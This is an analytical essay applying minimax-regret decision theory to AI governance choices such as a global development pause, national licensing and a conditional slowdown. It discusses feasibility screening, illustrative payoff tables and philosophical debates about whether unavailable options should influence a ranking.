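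The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", in the words of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

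None of this, as publicly described, obliges either government to limit training, admit inspectors or accept a penalty. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety, but *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as adding that "whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes that has a reason to sign a pause only if he expects to be able to verify compliance.

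### Is political will the only thing missing?

Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that the political will to adopt it was absent. Their technical judgement is more plausible than it may sound. Frontier AI needs thousands of expensive chips from a handful of factories, large data centres are hard to hide, and monitoring costs little compared with the data centres themselves. An agreement also doesn't require trust, because each side can gain even if it assumes the other will cheat when it can, provided cheating is slow and visible. Political will can appear quickly. Kokotajlo's example is the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to constant military coordination, even while Soviet spies were working inside the Manhattan Project.

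Others doubt that the two governments can get close to this. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so both countries have a lot to lose from restraint. In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes a deliberately modest approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", as the practical course. People who favour rapid development object instead that the dangers are speculative while the losses from delay, such as later cures for disease, are not.

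Political will and technical means are also harder to separate than the first camp suggests. Each year without an agreement leaves more chips to find and makes a given system cheaper to train, so limits that looked sufficient in 2025 may not be sufficient by the time governments are willing to adopt them. Much of the political will required is willingness to punish a nuclear-armed rival promptly, on evidence that may be ambiguous, and monitoring devices can't create that willingness.

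In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) orders four plans by how much will to address the risk each assumes, from most to least. His Plan A, a separate proposal from the AI Futures Project's, assumes strong international cooperation and gains about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on a leading company's two-to-nine-month lead over its rivals, and in Plan D a small team inside a company works with limited computing power. An analyst who considers only a perfect pause and voluntary standards leaves out most of this range.

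Supporters of a deal don't claim it is likely. *AI 2040* gives its plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Combined with Kokotajlo's 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, that leaves a chance of roughly 4 to 17 per cent that the plan both happens and avoids catastrophe. These are guesses by a few people and may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. But even a government that accepted the most optimistic of them could choose only to *seek* such a deal, whereas the perfect pause in the worked example is a deal already obtained, obeyed and ended on time.

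### Has anyone ranked AI policies by minimax regret?

Nobody appears to have published a minimax-regret ranking of AI policies. Several writers on AI governance have recommended related methods for planning without agreed probabilities. In robust decision making, analysts use a computer model to simulate thousands of scenarios and look for policies that do tolerably well in nearly all of them. Another approach is to decide in advance which signs should make a government change course. These writers describe what the methods could do for AI policy but don't supply a table of policies, scenarios and regrets, and some of them complain that hardly anyone has tried the methods.

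The worked example shows that adding a perfect pause to the list of options can change which policy the minimax-regret rule recommends, but no government is known to have chosen licensing over a conditional slowdown for that reason.

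## How should a list of AI policies be screened for feasibility?

An analyst who lists a perfect global pause as one government's option is treating an outcome as an action, because the pause depends on the decisions of many governments, companies and researchers.

*Feasibility screening* means deciding, before comparing policies, which of them the decision maker could carry out. Under minimax regret, screening has to come before regrets are calculated, because an option removed later may already have set a benchmark for measuring the regret of other policies.

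### Feasible for whom, and by when?

The philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. Whether a policy is feasible therefore depends on who "we" are. If "we" are all the world's governments acting together, a global pause requires only that they decide to stop. If "we" are the American government, it also requires the consent of China and every other country that could build advanced AI. *Making sense of feasibility constraints* argues that a feasibility judgment can guide action only if it is made from the perspective of the agent who has to act.

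Climate researchers have faced the same problem for longer, because models keep producing paths to a safe climate that no single government can follow. In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, Jewell and Cherp divide the question into three: feasibility of what, when and where, and for whom? They point out that every constraint applies to a particular actor. For example, low profits may stop an investor from building a wind farm, and the prospect of voters losing their jobs may stop a minister from closing coal plants.

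Jewell and Cherp also warn against mistaking desirability for feasibility. A pause that would benefit everybody is desirable, but its feasibility depends on what each actor would have to give up and whether that actor could bear the loss. More than 50 countries, cities and states joined an alliance to phase out coal power, but their pledges covered less than 1 per cent of the emissions expected from the world's existing coal plants. The countries that joined tended to burn little coal or have old power stations. A long list of signatures on an AI treaty could be misleading in the same way, since a country with no advanced AI industry gives up little by signing.

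A later article, *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023), defines feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions". In its example, a woman's crossing of a lake is plausible if she gets a boat and learns to sail, feasible if she already has a boat and is learning, and probable if she can sail and needs something on the other shore. By this standard, a scenario in which every government obeys a pause can be consistent, and so plausible, without being feasible.

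Which policies count as feasible also depends on who will read the analysis. Jewell and Cherp discuss a 2014 study in which Jenkins estimated that the highest carbon tax the US public would tolerate was about a hundredth of the damage done by the emissions. He concluded that the ideal tax was politically infeasible and that the country also needed other climate policies. The study treated resistance from businesses and consumers as a fixed obstacle but assumed that policymakers could choose freely, because it was written to advise them. By the same reasoning, an analysis of AI policies for the White House should treat China's response as outside its control. An analysis for a joint American and Chinese commission could treat both governments as free to choose, but not the rest of the world.

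Feasibility also depends on the deadline. Silva, in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, argues that feasibility has a synchronic side, what an agent can do from where things stand now, and a diachronic side, what the agent could reach over time. A halt with inspections in both countries may be impossible next year because the equipment doesn't exist, but possible in five years if they start building it now. An analyst can judge whether a pause is feasible only after specifying an actor and a date.

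### Hard limits and political obstacles

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's account of feasibility includes two tests. The first is yes-or-no, and an option fails it if it conflicts with a *hard constraint*, which no effort could change, such as a law of logic or physics. The second ranks options by degree, so that one is more feasible than another if its agent would be more likely to succeed if they tried. This test considers *soft constraints*, such as weak institutions, high costs or hostile public opinion, which make success less likely but not impossible.

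A pause that one government *guarantees* fails the yes-or-no test, because other governments make their own decisions. A treaty that erases a published algorithm from everyone's memory also fails. A reluctant Senate, a distrustful rival and a shortage of inspectors are soft constraints, which people can change. Proposing a pause passes the test, and the analyst then has to estimate how likely the proposal is to succeed.

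If the analyst takes "on trying" to mean that every government tries to make the pause work, the pause looks likely to succeed, but this assumes away the main obstacle. Some philosophers object that the account overlooks whatever stops people from trying at all. When screening a single government's options, the analyst should take only that government's effort as given and treat the willingness of the others as a soft constraint.

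Critics have also called the distinction between hard and soft constraints false, an objection that Silva tries to answer. The objection has some force in AI policy, because nobody knows whether remote monitoring that two hostile governments both trust is still unfinished or can never be built. A soft constraint can also be so strong that success is practically impossible. An analyst who wants to strike out such options needs a cut-off, such as a 1 or 10 per cent chance of success. Setting any cut-off requires a judgment of probability, which the government chose minimax regret to avoid.

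### How officials and climate researchers screen options

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) gives rules for assessing proposals that use public money, and officials should also use it to assess regulations. Analysts begin with a longlist of anything that might feasibly meet the objectives. They then compare each entry with a set of critical success factors, the attributes an option needs in order to work. Five of these apply to every proposal:

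- It meets its objectives and fits with other policies.
- It is good value for money.
- Suppliers can provide what it needs.
- The public bodies involved can afford it.
- There are robust arrangements to deliver, monitor and evaluate it.

Analysts may add limits set by law, ethics, social acceptability or timing. They then shortlist about five options and work out the costs and benefits of each in detail.

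The UK government recommends that analysts list the possible choices under scope, solution, delivery, implementation and funding, and rate each choice green, amber or red. They then discard the red choices and combine the others into complete options. They must explain each rating in a brief paragraph that includes its evidence and assumptions. In an example about building roads between five cities, analysts reject doing all the work in one year but keep schedules of two and three years.

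This would be a useful way to examine a global pause. Funding an inspectorate might be rated green, a phased start amber, and participation by every country red. The Green Book calls such a condition a *dependency*, an external factor that an option needs to succeed but that is outside its direct control. Listing the dependencies of a pause would show how much of its payoff of 80 depends on other governments' decisions.

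Screening out impossible options matters more under minimax regret than under the Green Book's method, which compares shortlisted options mainly by their benefits minus their costs. That figure doesn't depend on what else is on the list, so an impossible option that passed the screen would waste the analysts' time but wouldn't change the order of the others. Under minimax regret, it could change their order.

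The screen also removes options for reasons other than impossibility, such as cost, and removing a losing option can change the winner. If analysts in the AI example rated strict licensing red because the government couldn't afford the new agency, the recommendation would change from the conditional slowdown to voluntary standards, as it did when the legislature ruled licensing out. Analysts therefore need as much evidence to give a red rating to a policy that nobody expected to win as to give one to the favourite.

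American environmental law has a shorter test. Since a 2023 amendment, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose. These criteria work well for choosing a pipeline route, but they don't mention political consent, so a global pause on AI development might pass the technical and economic tests on paper.

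### Grading feasibility instead of giving a verdict

Researchers have graded the feasibility of climate scenarios instead of giving each a yes-or-no verdict. *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues, 2021) uses 24 indicators of geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional limits to assess how hard each scenario would be to carry out in each decade. Each indicator has two thresholds, which separate low, medium and high concern. For example, concern is medium if nuclear power's share of electricity has to rise by 5 percentage points in a decade, and high if it has to rise by 10.

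When the method was applied to 90 scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C, the technological indicators raised no major concerns overall. The institutional indicators raised more concern, because many scenarios required fast emissions cuts in regions where governments were unlikely to be able to manage them. Proposals for an AI pause may have a similar weakness if counting chips proves easier than getting governments to act on the count.

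Brutschin and colleagues say that their framework shouldn't be read as a final judgment on feasibility, and that what looks difficult today may soon become attainable. Similarly, the thresholds in the IAM Consortium's *Feasibility Concern*, a set of criteria for climate scenarios, mark developments that would be unconventional but "not strictly impossible". Scenarios that don't report the relevant figure are labelled "not assigned". An analyst screening AI policies needs that label too, because missing evidence, for example on covert computing, shouldn't count as either a pass or a fail.

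Jewell and Cherp doubt that experts apply feasibility grades consistently. They cite an assessment in which electric vehicles faced barriers of public acceptance and institutional capacity but solar power faced none. The studies behind those ratings probably defined and measured the barriers differently. Combining the grades is even harder. Brutschin and colleagues use a geometric mean, which lets a good score on one dimension only partly make up for a bad score on another. This works better for comparing broad scenarios than for assessing a pause that needs all its conditions to hold. Excellent funding doesn't help a pause if inspectors can't detect violations, so the analyst should look at the worst grade before the average.

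Jewell and Cherp also warn that describing a plan's barriers in more detail can make people more confident in it, because the story becomes more vivid. Following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, they distinguish an *inside view*, which examines the plan and its obstacles in detail, from an *outside view*, which asks how similar plans turned out. They recommend defining exactly what has to happen, finding past cases that operated in a similar way, measuring how those turned out, and seeing where the new plan would fall among them. For a pause, the past cases would include arms control treaties.

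### Rewriting the perfect pause as an attempt

Suppose the perfect pause fails the screen and the analyst replaces it with something the government can do: propose a global pause, offer to pay for inspections, and promise to join if the others do. If the attempt succeeds, it has the same payoffs as the perfect pause, 80 if AI is hard to control and 15 if it is easy. If it fails, the payoffs are 12 and 70. (These figures are invented too.) A failed attempt does little better than voluntary standards in the hard scenario, because companies keep building AI during the negotiations. In the easy scenario, it delays some of the benefits.

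One way to put the attempt in the table is to average over success and failure. Let *q* be the chance of success, and assume it is the same in both scenarios. The expected payoffs of the attempt are then:

- if AI is hard to control: 80*q* + 12(1 − *q*) = 12 + 68*q*
- if AI is easy to control: 15*q* + 70(1 − *q*) = 70 − 55*q*

The payoffs of the other three policies don't change. The table gives each policy's largest regret for four values of *q*, with the smallest in bold.

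| Chance of success | Attempt's payoff if hard | Voluntary standards | Licensing | Slowdown | Attempted pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 20 | 30 | **15** | 31 |
| 50% | 46 | 36 | 30 | **24** | 47.5 |
| 60% | 52.8 | 42.8 | **30** | 30.8 | 53 |
| 100% | 80 | 70 | **50** | 58 | 75 |

If the chance *q* is below about 26 per cent, the attempt is worth less than licensing in the hard scenario, so it sets no benchmark and has no effect on the other policies. Above about 41 per cent, licensing overtakes voluntary standards for second place. Licensing overtakes the slowdown as well only if the attempt's payoff in the hard scenario, 12 + 68*q*, exceeds the switching value of 52, which requires *q* to be above 40/68, or about 59 per cent.

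Attempting a pause never ranks first. Its largest regret is 20 + 55*q*, which occurs in the easy scenario. An attempt that is more likely to succeed scores worse because a successful pause is harmful in that scenario.

An analyst who uses this model only needs to know whether *q* is above or below 0.59. The AI Futures Project gave its own, less demanding plan a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. A government that put the chance of a successful pause in that range would keep the conditional slowdown.

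### Making success part of the scenario

The analyst could instead treat the response of other governments as one more uncertain fact, since the government doesn't know whether they would go along with a pause if asked. Combined with the uncertainty about AI control, this gives four scenarios. If AI is hard to control, attempting a pause scores 80 if the other governments go along and 12 if they don't. If AI is easy to control, the scores are 15 and 70. The columns below show each policy's regrets, measured against benchmarks of 80, 30, 90 and 90, in that order.

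| Policy | Hard, pause would succeed | Hard, pause would fail | Easy, pause would succeed | Easy, pause would fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 70 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Strict national licensing | 50 | 0 | 30 | 30 | **50** |
| Conditional slowdown | 58 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 58 |
| Attempted pause | 0 | 18 | 75 | 20 | 75 |

Licensing ranks first, and each policy's largest regret is the same as it was when the list included the perfect pause. The result would be the same even if other governments had a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing, because the table doesn't include probabilities.

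### Why the two models disagree

Both models describe the same attempt with the same payoffs, but they handle possible failure differently. One averages the payoffs from success and failure before applying minimax regret, so a small chance of success adds little to the hard benchmark. The other uses four scenarios and gives success its own column. Every realistic policy except the attempt then has its largest regret in that column or in the easy scenario, so an unlikely success counts as much as a certain one.

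Averaging assumes that someone can defend a value for *q*, as an insurer can for house fires, while the four-scenario model assumes that nothing is known about *q* except that success is possible. Most governments would be somewhere in between. If advisers agree only that *q* lies within a range, the analyst can calculate each policy's regret at both ends and keep the larger. In this example the choice depends on the upper end, and licensing wins only if that end is above 0.59. A range of one number is the same as averaging, and a range from 0 to 1 gives the same largest regrets as the four-scenario model.

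An analyst who averages also has to explain why the government can assign a probability to a treaty but not to AI being hard to control. A reasonable answer is that states have negotiated many treaties, and that record can support at least a range of probabilities, whereas nobody has a record of controlling AI systems more capable than people.

In the four-scenario model, regret measured against the benchmark of 80 is a real loss. If other governments would agree, a government that knew this could choose the attempt and get 80, so licensing's regret of 50 is regret in Manski's sense.

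This holds only if the scenario is possible, so the analyst now has to screen the scenarios for feasibility instead of the policies. Perhaps no negotiation could produce a pause that everybody obeys, and the best possible outcome is one that some parties violate, worth 50 if AI is hard to control. That is below the switching value of 52, so the slowdown would win again. With this model, the analyst should argue about how good the best achievable pause would be, because its likelihood doesn't affect the ranking.

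The table is also based on the assumption that the other policies have the same payoffs whether or not foreign governments would accept a pause. That is doubtful, since governments willing to stop altogether would probably also be willing to match a conditional slowdown. If this raised the slowdown's payoff from 22 to 35 in the scenario where AI is hard to control and the pause would succeed, the slowdown's largest regret would fall to 45, and it would rank above licensing, whose largest regret is 50.

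### What screening leaves unrepaired

One government could carry out any of the four policies in the last table. Even so, the attempted pause ranks last, and adding it moves the recommendation from the slowdown to licensing. This violates the choice version of IIA, and restoring independence requires changing the rule itself.

Screening gives the government a list of benchmarks that it can defend. If somebody asks why licensing has a regret of 50, the government can point to an action it might have taken and a result that might have followed. But screening also gives interested parties something new to argue about. A company that expects to do well under licensing has a reason to insist that an attempted pause is feasible, even if it would hate to see one succeed.

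### Can calling an option infeasible help make it so?

The most serious objection to screening is that calling a policy infeasible can make it less feasible. Governments join treaties partly because they expect others to join. Suppose an influential report strikes a global pause off its list as infeasible. Officials stop preparing for one, nobody funds the inspection equipment, and foreign governments notice. The chance of a pause falls, and the report appears to have been right. Jewell and Cherp argue that a sound feasibility assessment should avoid ruling options out prematurely.

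Leaving an option on the list can make it look more feasible than it is. Jewell and Cherp describe complaints that climate modellers made large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air look feasible merely by including it in their scenarios. Researchers who work closely with officials may also be reluctant to tell them that a target is out of reach. In AI policy, such a mistake could lead to a much worse outcome. On the invented figures, if AI is hard to control, a government that relied on a pause and saw it fail would get 12, when licensing would have given it 30.

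Screening does less harm if the analyst removes only the option that assumes success and keeps the option of trying. The analyst can also list steps that would make a later attempt more likely to succeed, such as developing inspection equipment, training inspectors or negotiating a smaller agreement first. Brutschin and colleagues suggest international cooperation, financial support and capacity building as ways to ease institutional constraints. In the scenarios they studied, a ten-year delay in climate policy significantly raised the overall level of concern. When scoring a preparatory step, the analyst has to include the value of the later choices it makes possible, because a step such as building inspection equipment achieves little in its first year.

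A judgment that an option is infeasible should name the actor, the deadline and the date of the evidence. For example, "The American government could not obtain a verified pause by the end of 2028, given what it knew in December 2026" lets readers see whose powers the analyst considered and when the judgment expires, whereas "A verified pause is infeasible" discourages everybody indefinitely. Forecasters have been badly wrong about energy demand, the growth of nuclear power and the cost of solar panels, so an undated verdict on AI diplomacy deserves little trust. The UK government tells analysts that they may need to return to the longlist when new evidence changes their view of a shortlisted option. An analyst of AI policy should do so after an election, a serious AI accident or a successful trial of inspection equipment.

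These replies don't fully answer the objection. Even a dated "not yet" can discourage a hesitant government. And if the analyst keeps the attempt on the list and treats its success as a separate scenario, the regrets are the same as for the perfect pause. An analyst who wants to keep ambitious options on the list without letting them decide the ranking has to justify an upper limit on the chance of success, or on how good success would be.

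### A procedure for an AI policy list

The steps below combine the official methods with the two models of an attempt. The first pass can be quick. The UK government's *Guide to feasibility studies in programmes and projects* describes an initial study that determines only whether there are viable ways to deliver a change within the expected constraints, and leaves detailed costs and benefits for later.

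1. **Name the decision maker and the deadline.** "The American government, acting by the end of 2028" is specific enough to test. "Humanity" isn't.
2. **Write every option as an action.** It should begin with a verb such as propose, fund, license, inspect or sign. If an entry describes a result, replace it with the action meant to produce that result.
3. **List what each action depends on.** Include the consent of other governments, equipment that doesn't exist yet and laws that a legislature still has to pass.
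4. **Strike out only what conflicts with a hard limit.** Keep politically difficult options, grade the difficulty and write down the reason. Where evidence is missing, say so instead of guessing a grade.
5. **Set payoffs from comparable cases.** The Green Book requires analysts to correct for optimism by raising their estimates of costs and durations and lowering their estimates of benefits. A payoff that assumes full compliance needs the same treatment.
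6. **Choose how to represent failure.** If past cases support a range for the chance of success, average within the option at both ends of the range. If they don't, make success a scenario, and ask whether the best version of it could really happen.
7. **Calculate the benchmarks and record which option sets each one.** Then remove the doubtful options, one at a time and in groups of similar ones, and recalculate. If the recommendation changes, report both results and the switching value.
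8. **Date the list and name the events that would reopen it.**

For the attempted pause, step 7 would give the government two results. With the chance of success limited to 20 per cent, the recommendation is the conditional slowdown, whether or not the attempted pause is on the list. Without that limit, the recommendation is strict licensing, unless the best pause that anyone could negotiate is worth less than 52 in the hard scenario, in which case it is again the conditional slowdown.

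## Is it irrational to let an unavailable option count?

Even after a careful feasibility screen, a losing option can change the recommendation. The attempted pause ranked last, yet including it changed the choice from the slowdown to licensing. Some decision theorists think nothing could justify this. Others defend it, but their reasons are much stronger for counting options that the decision maker has, or once had, than for counting ideal ones.

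### Chernoff's intuition

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable strategy shouldn't influence the choice among the others. In *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set, two friends choose chocolate cake from a menu that also offers lemon cake and ice cream. The waiter then says that the ice cream is unavailable, and it would be absurd for them to switch to lemon cake for that reason.

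Minimax regret wouldn't change the choice either, because the example has only one scenario. The best option has zero regret, and removing a worse one doesn't change that. But suppose the friends don't know whether the kitchen is good, and the desserts have the same payoffs as the AI policies: 90 for chocolate cake if the kitchen is good and 10 if it is poor, 75 and 22 for lemon cake, and 60 and 30 for ice cream. The minimax-regret choice is then lemon cake, but it changes to chocolate cake when the ice cream runs out.

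This is less obviously absurd. While the ice cream was available, ordering chocolate cake in a poor kitchen would have left the friends 20 points short of the best dessert. Without the ice cream, it leaves them only 12 points short. Someone who judges options by the size of the possible mistake therefore has a reason to switch. Chernoff could still reply that the cakes taste the same as before.

Charles Manski doesn't find the objection compelling, because Chernoff supported it only with his own sense of what a reasonable rule would do. Manski points out that no theorem shows that people ought to obey such axioms, so theorists have to appeal to introspection. Leonard Savage, too, simply asked his readers to agree that his maxims were rational. In Manski's view, a planner needs to choose reasonably from the menu she actually faces, whether or not that choice fits the ones she would make from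 hypothetical menus.

This is a good defence of choosing the conditional slowdown when licensing is also available, but not of adding a perfect pause to the comparison, because the government can't choose a perfect pause.

### Everest and the nirvana approach

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen criticizes philosophers who try to describe a perfectly just society instead of comparing the societies people could have. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) quotes his conclusion that identifying fully just arrangements is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing policies. Sen illustrates this by pointing out that nobody needs to know that Everest is the highest mountain to compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley.

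The mountains correspond to policies in a single scenario. McKinley is about 6,190 metres high and Kilimanjaro 5,895, which puts them 2,659 and 2,954 metres below Everest, at 8,849 metres. McKinley ranks above Kilimanjaro whether we measure down from Everest or from an imaginary peak of 20,000 metres. In the same way, a higher benchmark never changes the order of policies within one scenario.

A reviewer for the French site La Vie des idées mentions a possible reply to Sen, that mountains are easy to compare because height is a simple and familiar measure. AI policies have a separate "height" in each scenario. Voluntary standards do better than licensing in one scenario and worse in the other, so the government needs a way to combine the two comparisons. Under minimax regret, that combination depends on the benchmark, the best option in each scenario, so the benchmark can affect how the two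 policies rank.

Sen's conclusion that an ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing options still applies here. Minimax regret can rank the three realistic policies without the perfect pause, using only the best of them in each scenario. The flawless treaty, worth 95 in both scenarios, doesn't tell us which policy is closest to it overall, because licensing comes closest in one scenario and voluntary standards in the other. openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and Idea of Justice* retells Sen's similar point that believing the *Mona Lisa* is the perfect picture doesn't tell someone how to rank a Picasso against a Van Gogh. But while knowing about Everest is merely useless for comparing smaller mountains, adding the perfect pause changes which policy the government adopts.

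The economist Harold Demsetz attacked ideals more directly in 1969. The Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his distinction between judging institutions by the *nirvana approach*, which compares an imperfect existing arrangement with an ideal, and by the *comparative institution approach*, which compares alternatives that could exist. Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) lists: that the grass is always greener elsewhere, that lunch can be free, and that people could be different.

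The perfect pause is prone to all three. The analyst credits it with averting most of the danger without having studied a real pause, assigns no cost to inspections, and assumes that no government or company will cheat.

Demsetz was mainly warning against condemning an institution because it falls short of an ideal. Minimax regret avoids the simplest form of that mistake, since it compares the realistic policies with one another and ranks the perfect pause last. The ideal still adds 50 points to the slowdown's regret if AI is hard to control. Demsetz's argument is a good reason to remove those points, but not the other 8, which come from comparing the slowdown with licensing. Chernoff's objection, if correct, would rule out both sets of points.

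### The guest who changed his order

People can also learn from a menu about the options they already had. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the standard example in 1957, and Zalkind (2008) quotes it in full in *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*. A man enters a modest restaurant in an unfamiliar city, and the waiter offers him salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00. He would order steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he isn't sure about this one, so he asks for salmon. The waiter then returns to say that the chef also has fried snails and frog's legs. The man hates both, but they suggest that the restaurant is good, so he changes his order to steak.

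His change of mind violates the choice version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but it is sensible. He believes that only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs, so he now has less reason to fear a bad steak.

The example doesn't support minimax regret, although it is often taken to show that menu dependence can be rational. To use invented figures, suppose the steak is worth 10 to him if the kitchen is good and 2 if it is poor, and the salmon is worth 7 and 6. If he maximizes expected value, he should order steak once he thinks the chance of a good kitchen is above about 57 per cent, and seeing snails on the menu could easily raise his estimate that far. Under minimax regret, he orders salmon, because its largest regret is 3 and the steak's is 4. The snails are worth 0 to him in either kitchen, so adding them to the menu doesn't change these regrets, and he still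 orders salmon. He would switch to steak only if seeing the snails convinced him that a poor kitchen was impossible and he deleted that scenario.

So the snails don't affect a minimax-regret ranking, even though they are informative, while a perfect pause can affect it even though it may not be informative. Luce and Raiffa didn't count the restaurant example as a failure of their axiom, because they applied the axiom only where a new option doesn't change what the decision maker knows about the scenarios. Where it does, they said the decision maker should redefine the scenarios first.

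Zalkind turns this into a practical test. When a new and inferior option appears, the analyst should let the decision maker reconsider every earlier assessment. A reversal in the order of the old options is justified if it results from changed assessments, and unjustified if the method produces it when no assessment has changed. In his example of an unjustified reversal, a visitor from space offers a woman two boxes. She picks one, then switches to the other when a second visitor brings out a third box she knows nothing about.

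By this test, the perfect pause causes an unjustified reversal, because the six original payoffs stay the same. But strict licensing does too, because adding it to a menu of voluntary standards and the slowdown reverses the order of those two without changing their payoffs. Someone who accepts the test should therefore object to minimax regret itself, even when every option is feasible.

In another of Sen's cases, an acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather accept than go home. If he offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you may decide to go home, because you have learned something about him. In a further case, a polite guest leaves the last apple in a bowl but would take one if there were two. The second apple changes what taking an apple amounts to, because she would no longer be depriving anybody else, though she learns nothing new about the first apple.

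In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. A violation of IIA calls for an explanation, but it doesn't by itself prove irrationality. The guest can explain his choice of steak by mentioning the kitchen, and a government that switches from the slowdown to licensing needs an explanation too.

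### Does a perfect pause tell a government anything?

Thinking about an ideal can reveal a capability the analyst had missed. Suppose that, while working out how a perfect pause would be enforced, the analyst realizes a licensing agency could use the same chip inspections to catch unlicensed projects. In the scenario where AI is hard to control, this raises licensing's payoff from 30 to, say, 45. The analyst should then correct that figure and take the pause off the list. The largest regrets become 23 for the slowdown, 30 for licensing and 35 for voluntary standards, so the slowdown still ranks first. Licensing would overtake it only if its payoff in that scenario were above 52.

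The exercise might instead suggest a new policy, such as joint inspections with whichever countries are willing. If this policy is worth 50 when AI is hard to control and 70 when it is easy, it becomes the recommendation because its largest regret is 20, compared with 28 for the slowdown. Here, too, the analyst no longer needs the perfect pause once its useful part has become a feasible policy.

A *proposal* for a pause may be informative in the way the snails were. If the engineers who build the most advanced systems ask for one, that is some evidence that AI is hard to control. But the government has this evidence whether or not the pause appears in the table. As with the snails, minimax regret uses no probabilities that the evidence could change.

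If the analyst merely stipulated the pause's payoff, we can't learn anything from it. Raising the figure past its switching value changes the recommendation, even though nobody has discovered anything new about AI, licensing or other governments.

### What minimax regret gains by depending on the menu

Some theorists accept menu dependence without appealing to information. If people care about how far their choice fell short of what they could have had, then the other available options must matter to them, so an axiom that rules out menu dependence also rules out caring about regret.

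Jörg Stoye's axioms make the trade-off clearer. They include John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *independence* requirement, which is different from IIA. Under independence, if every option has the same chance of being replaced by the same thing, that chance shouldn't affect the choice.

Suppose there is an even chance that a court will replace whatever policy the government adopts with a ban on AI research, worth 30 if AI is hard to control and −20 if it is easy. Averaging each policy's payoffs with those of the ban gives:

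| Policy | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 20 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Strict national licensing | 30 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Conditional slowdown | 26 | 27.5 | **26** | **7.5** |

Maximin picked licensing before and now picks the slowdown, although the court's ban is equally likely whatever the government does. Under minimax regret, every regret falls by half, so the order stays the same. Maximin therefore violates independence, though its rankings don't depend on what else is on the menu. Minimax regret satisfies independence but violates IIA, because adding or removing an option can change how the others rank. Expected value satisfies both conditions, but it requires probabilities for the scenarios. A government that won't supply them has to give up one of the two conditions, and it isn't obvious that giving up IIA is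 worse.

That is a respectable case for minimax regret, but it doesn't extend to ideal options. Stoye's axioms concern what a person should choose from a menu of available options, so they don't justify adding an option nobody could choose as a benchmark. The argument from caring about regret is also limited to available options. A government that adopts the slowdown can regret passing over licensing. It can wish that the whole world had agreed to stop, but it had no chance to make that happen.

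### Opportunities that the decision maker once had

The best argument for counting an unavailable option applies to options that were once available. Introspection suggests that people do count these. Halpern and Leung describe a job seeker who compares the current openings with those she might have had if she had chosen a different career years ago. In their exam example, counting a lost option also keeps a plan from being abandoned.

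If the student forgets on the second day that she could have studied on both days, she plays again, even though she had ranked playing on both days below playing and then studying. She has learned nothing new about the exam. If she still counts the option of studying on both days, she studies on the second day as she intended.

Consequentialists, such as Peter Hammond and Mark Machina, object that only the options still open should matter. Another of Halpern and Leung's examples shows what is at stake. Ann and Ben have reached the same point and can each choose *A* or *B*. Earlier, each turned down a different third option. (The names are added here, but the payoffs are Halpern and Leung's.)

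| Option | Payoff in scenario 1 | Payoff in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 2.1 | 1 |
| *B* | 1 | 2 |
| Option that Ann turned down | 3 | 0 |
| Option that Ben turned down | 0 | 3 |

At the start, Ann planned to choose *A*, which had a largest regret of 1, compared with 2 for *B*. Ben planned to choose *B*, which had a largest regret of 1.1, compared with 2 for *A*. If both now forget the options they turned down, they face identical problems, and both should choose *A* under minimax regret because its largest regret is 1, compared with 1.1 for *B*. Ben then abandons his plan without any new reason to do so. If both remember those options, each keeps to the original plan, but two people with the same options and the same information choose differently.

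A consequentialist finds the second result irrational, while someone who values sticking to plans finds the first irrational. Minimax regret can't avoid both results. Halpern and Leung report a related theorem by the economist Takashi Hayashi. If someone leaves lost opportunities out of the comparison and still never reverses a plan, then after the first decision they must act as though a single probability distribution were correct. The rest of the menu then no longer matters.

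Remembering lost opportunities also does not always stop the student from changing her plan when new information arrives. In another example, which uses a version of the rule with weighted probabilities, she plans to play and then study. Overnight she learns whether the exam will be hard or easy, and in either case she now prefers to play.

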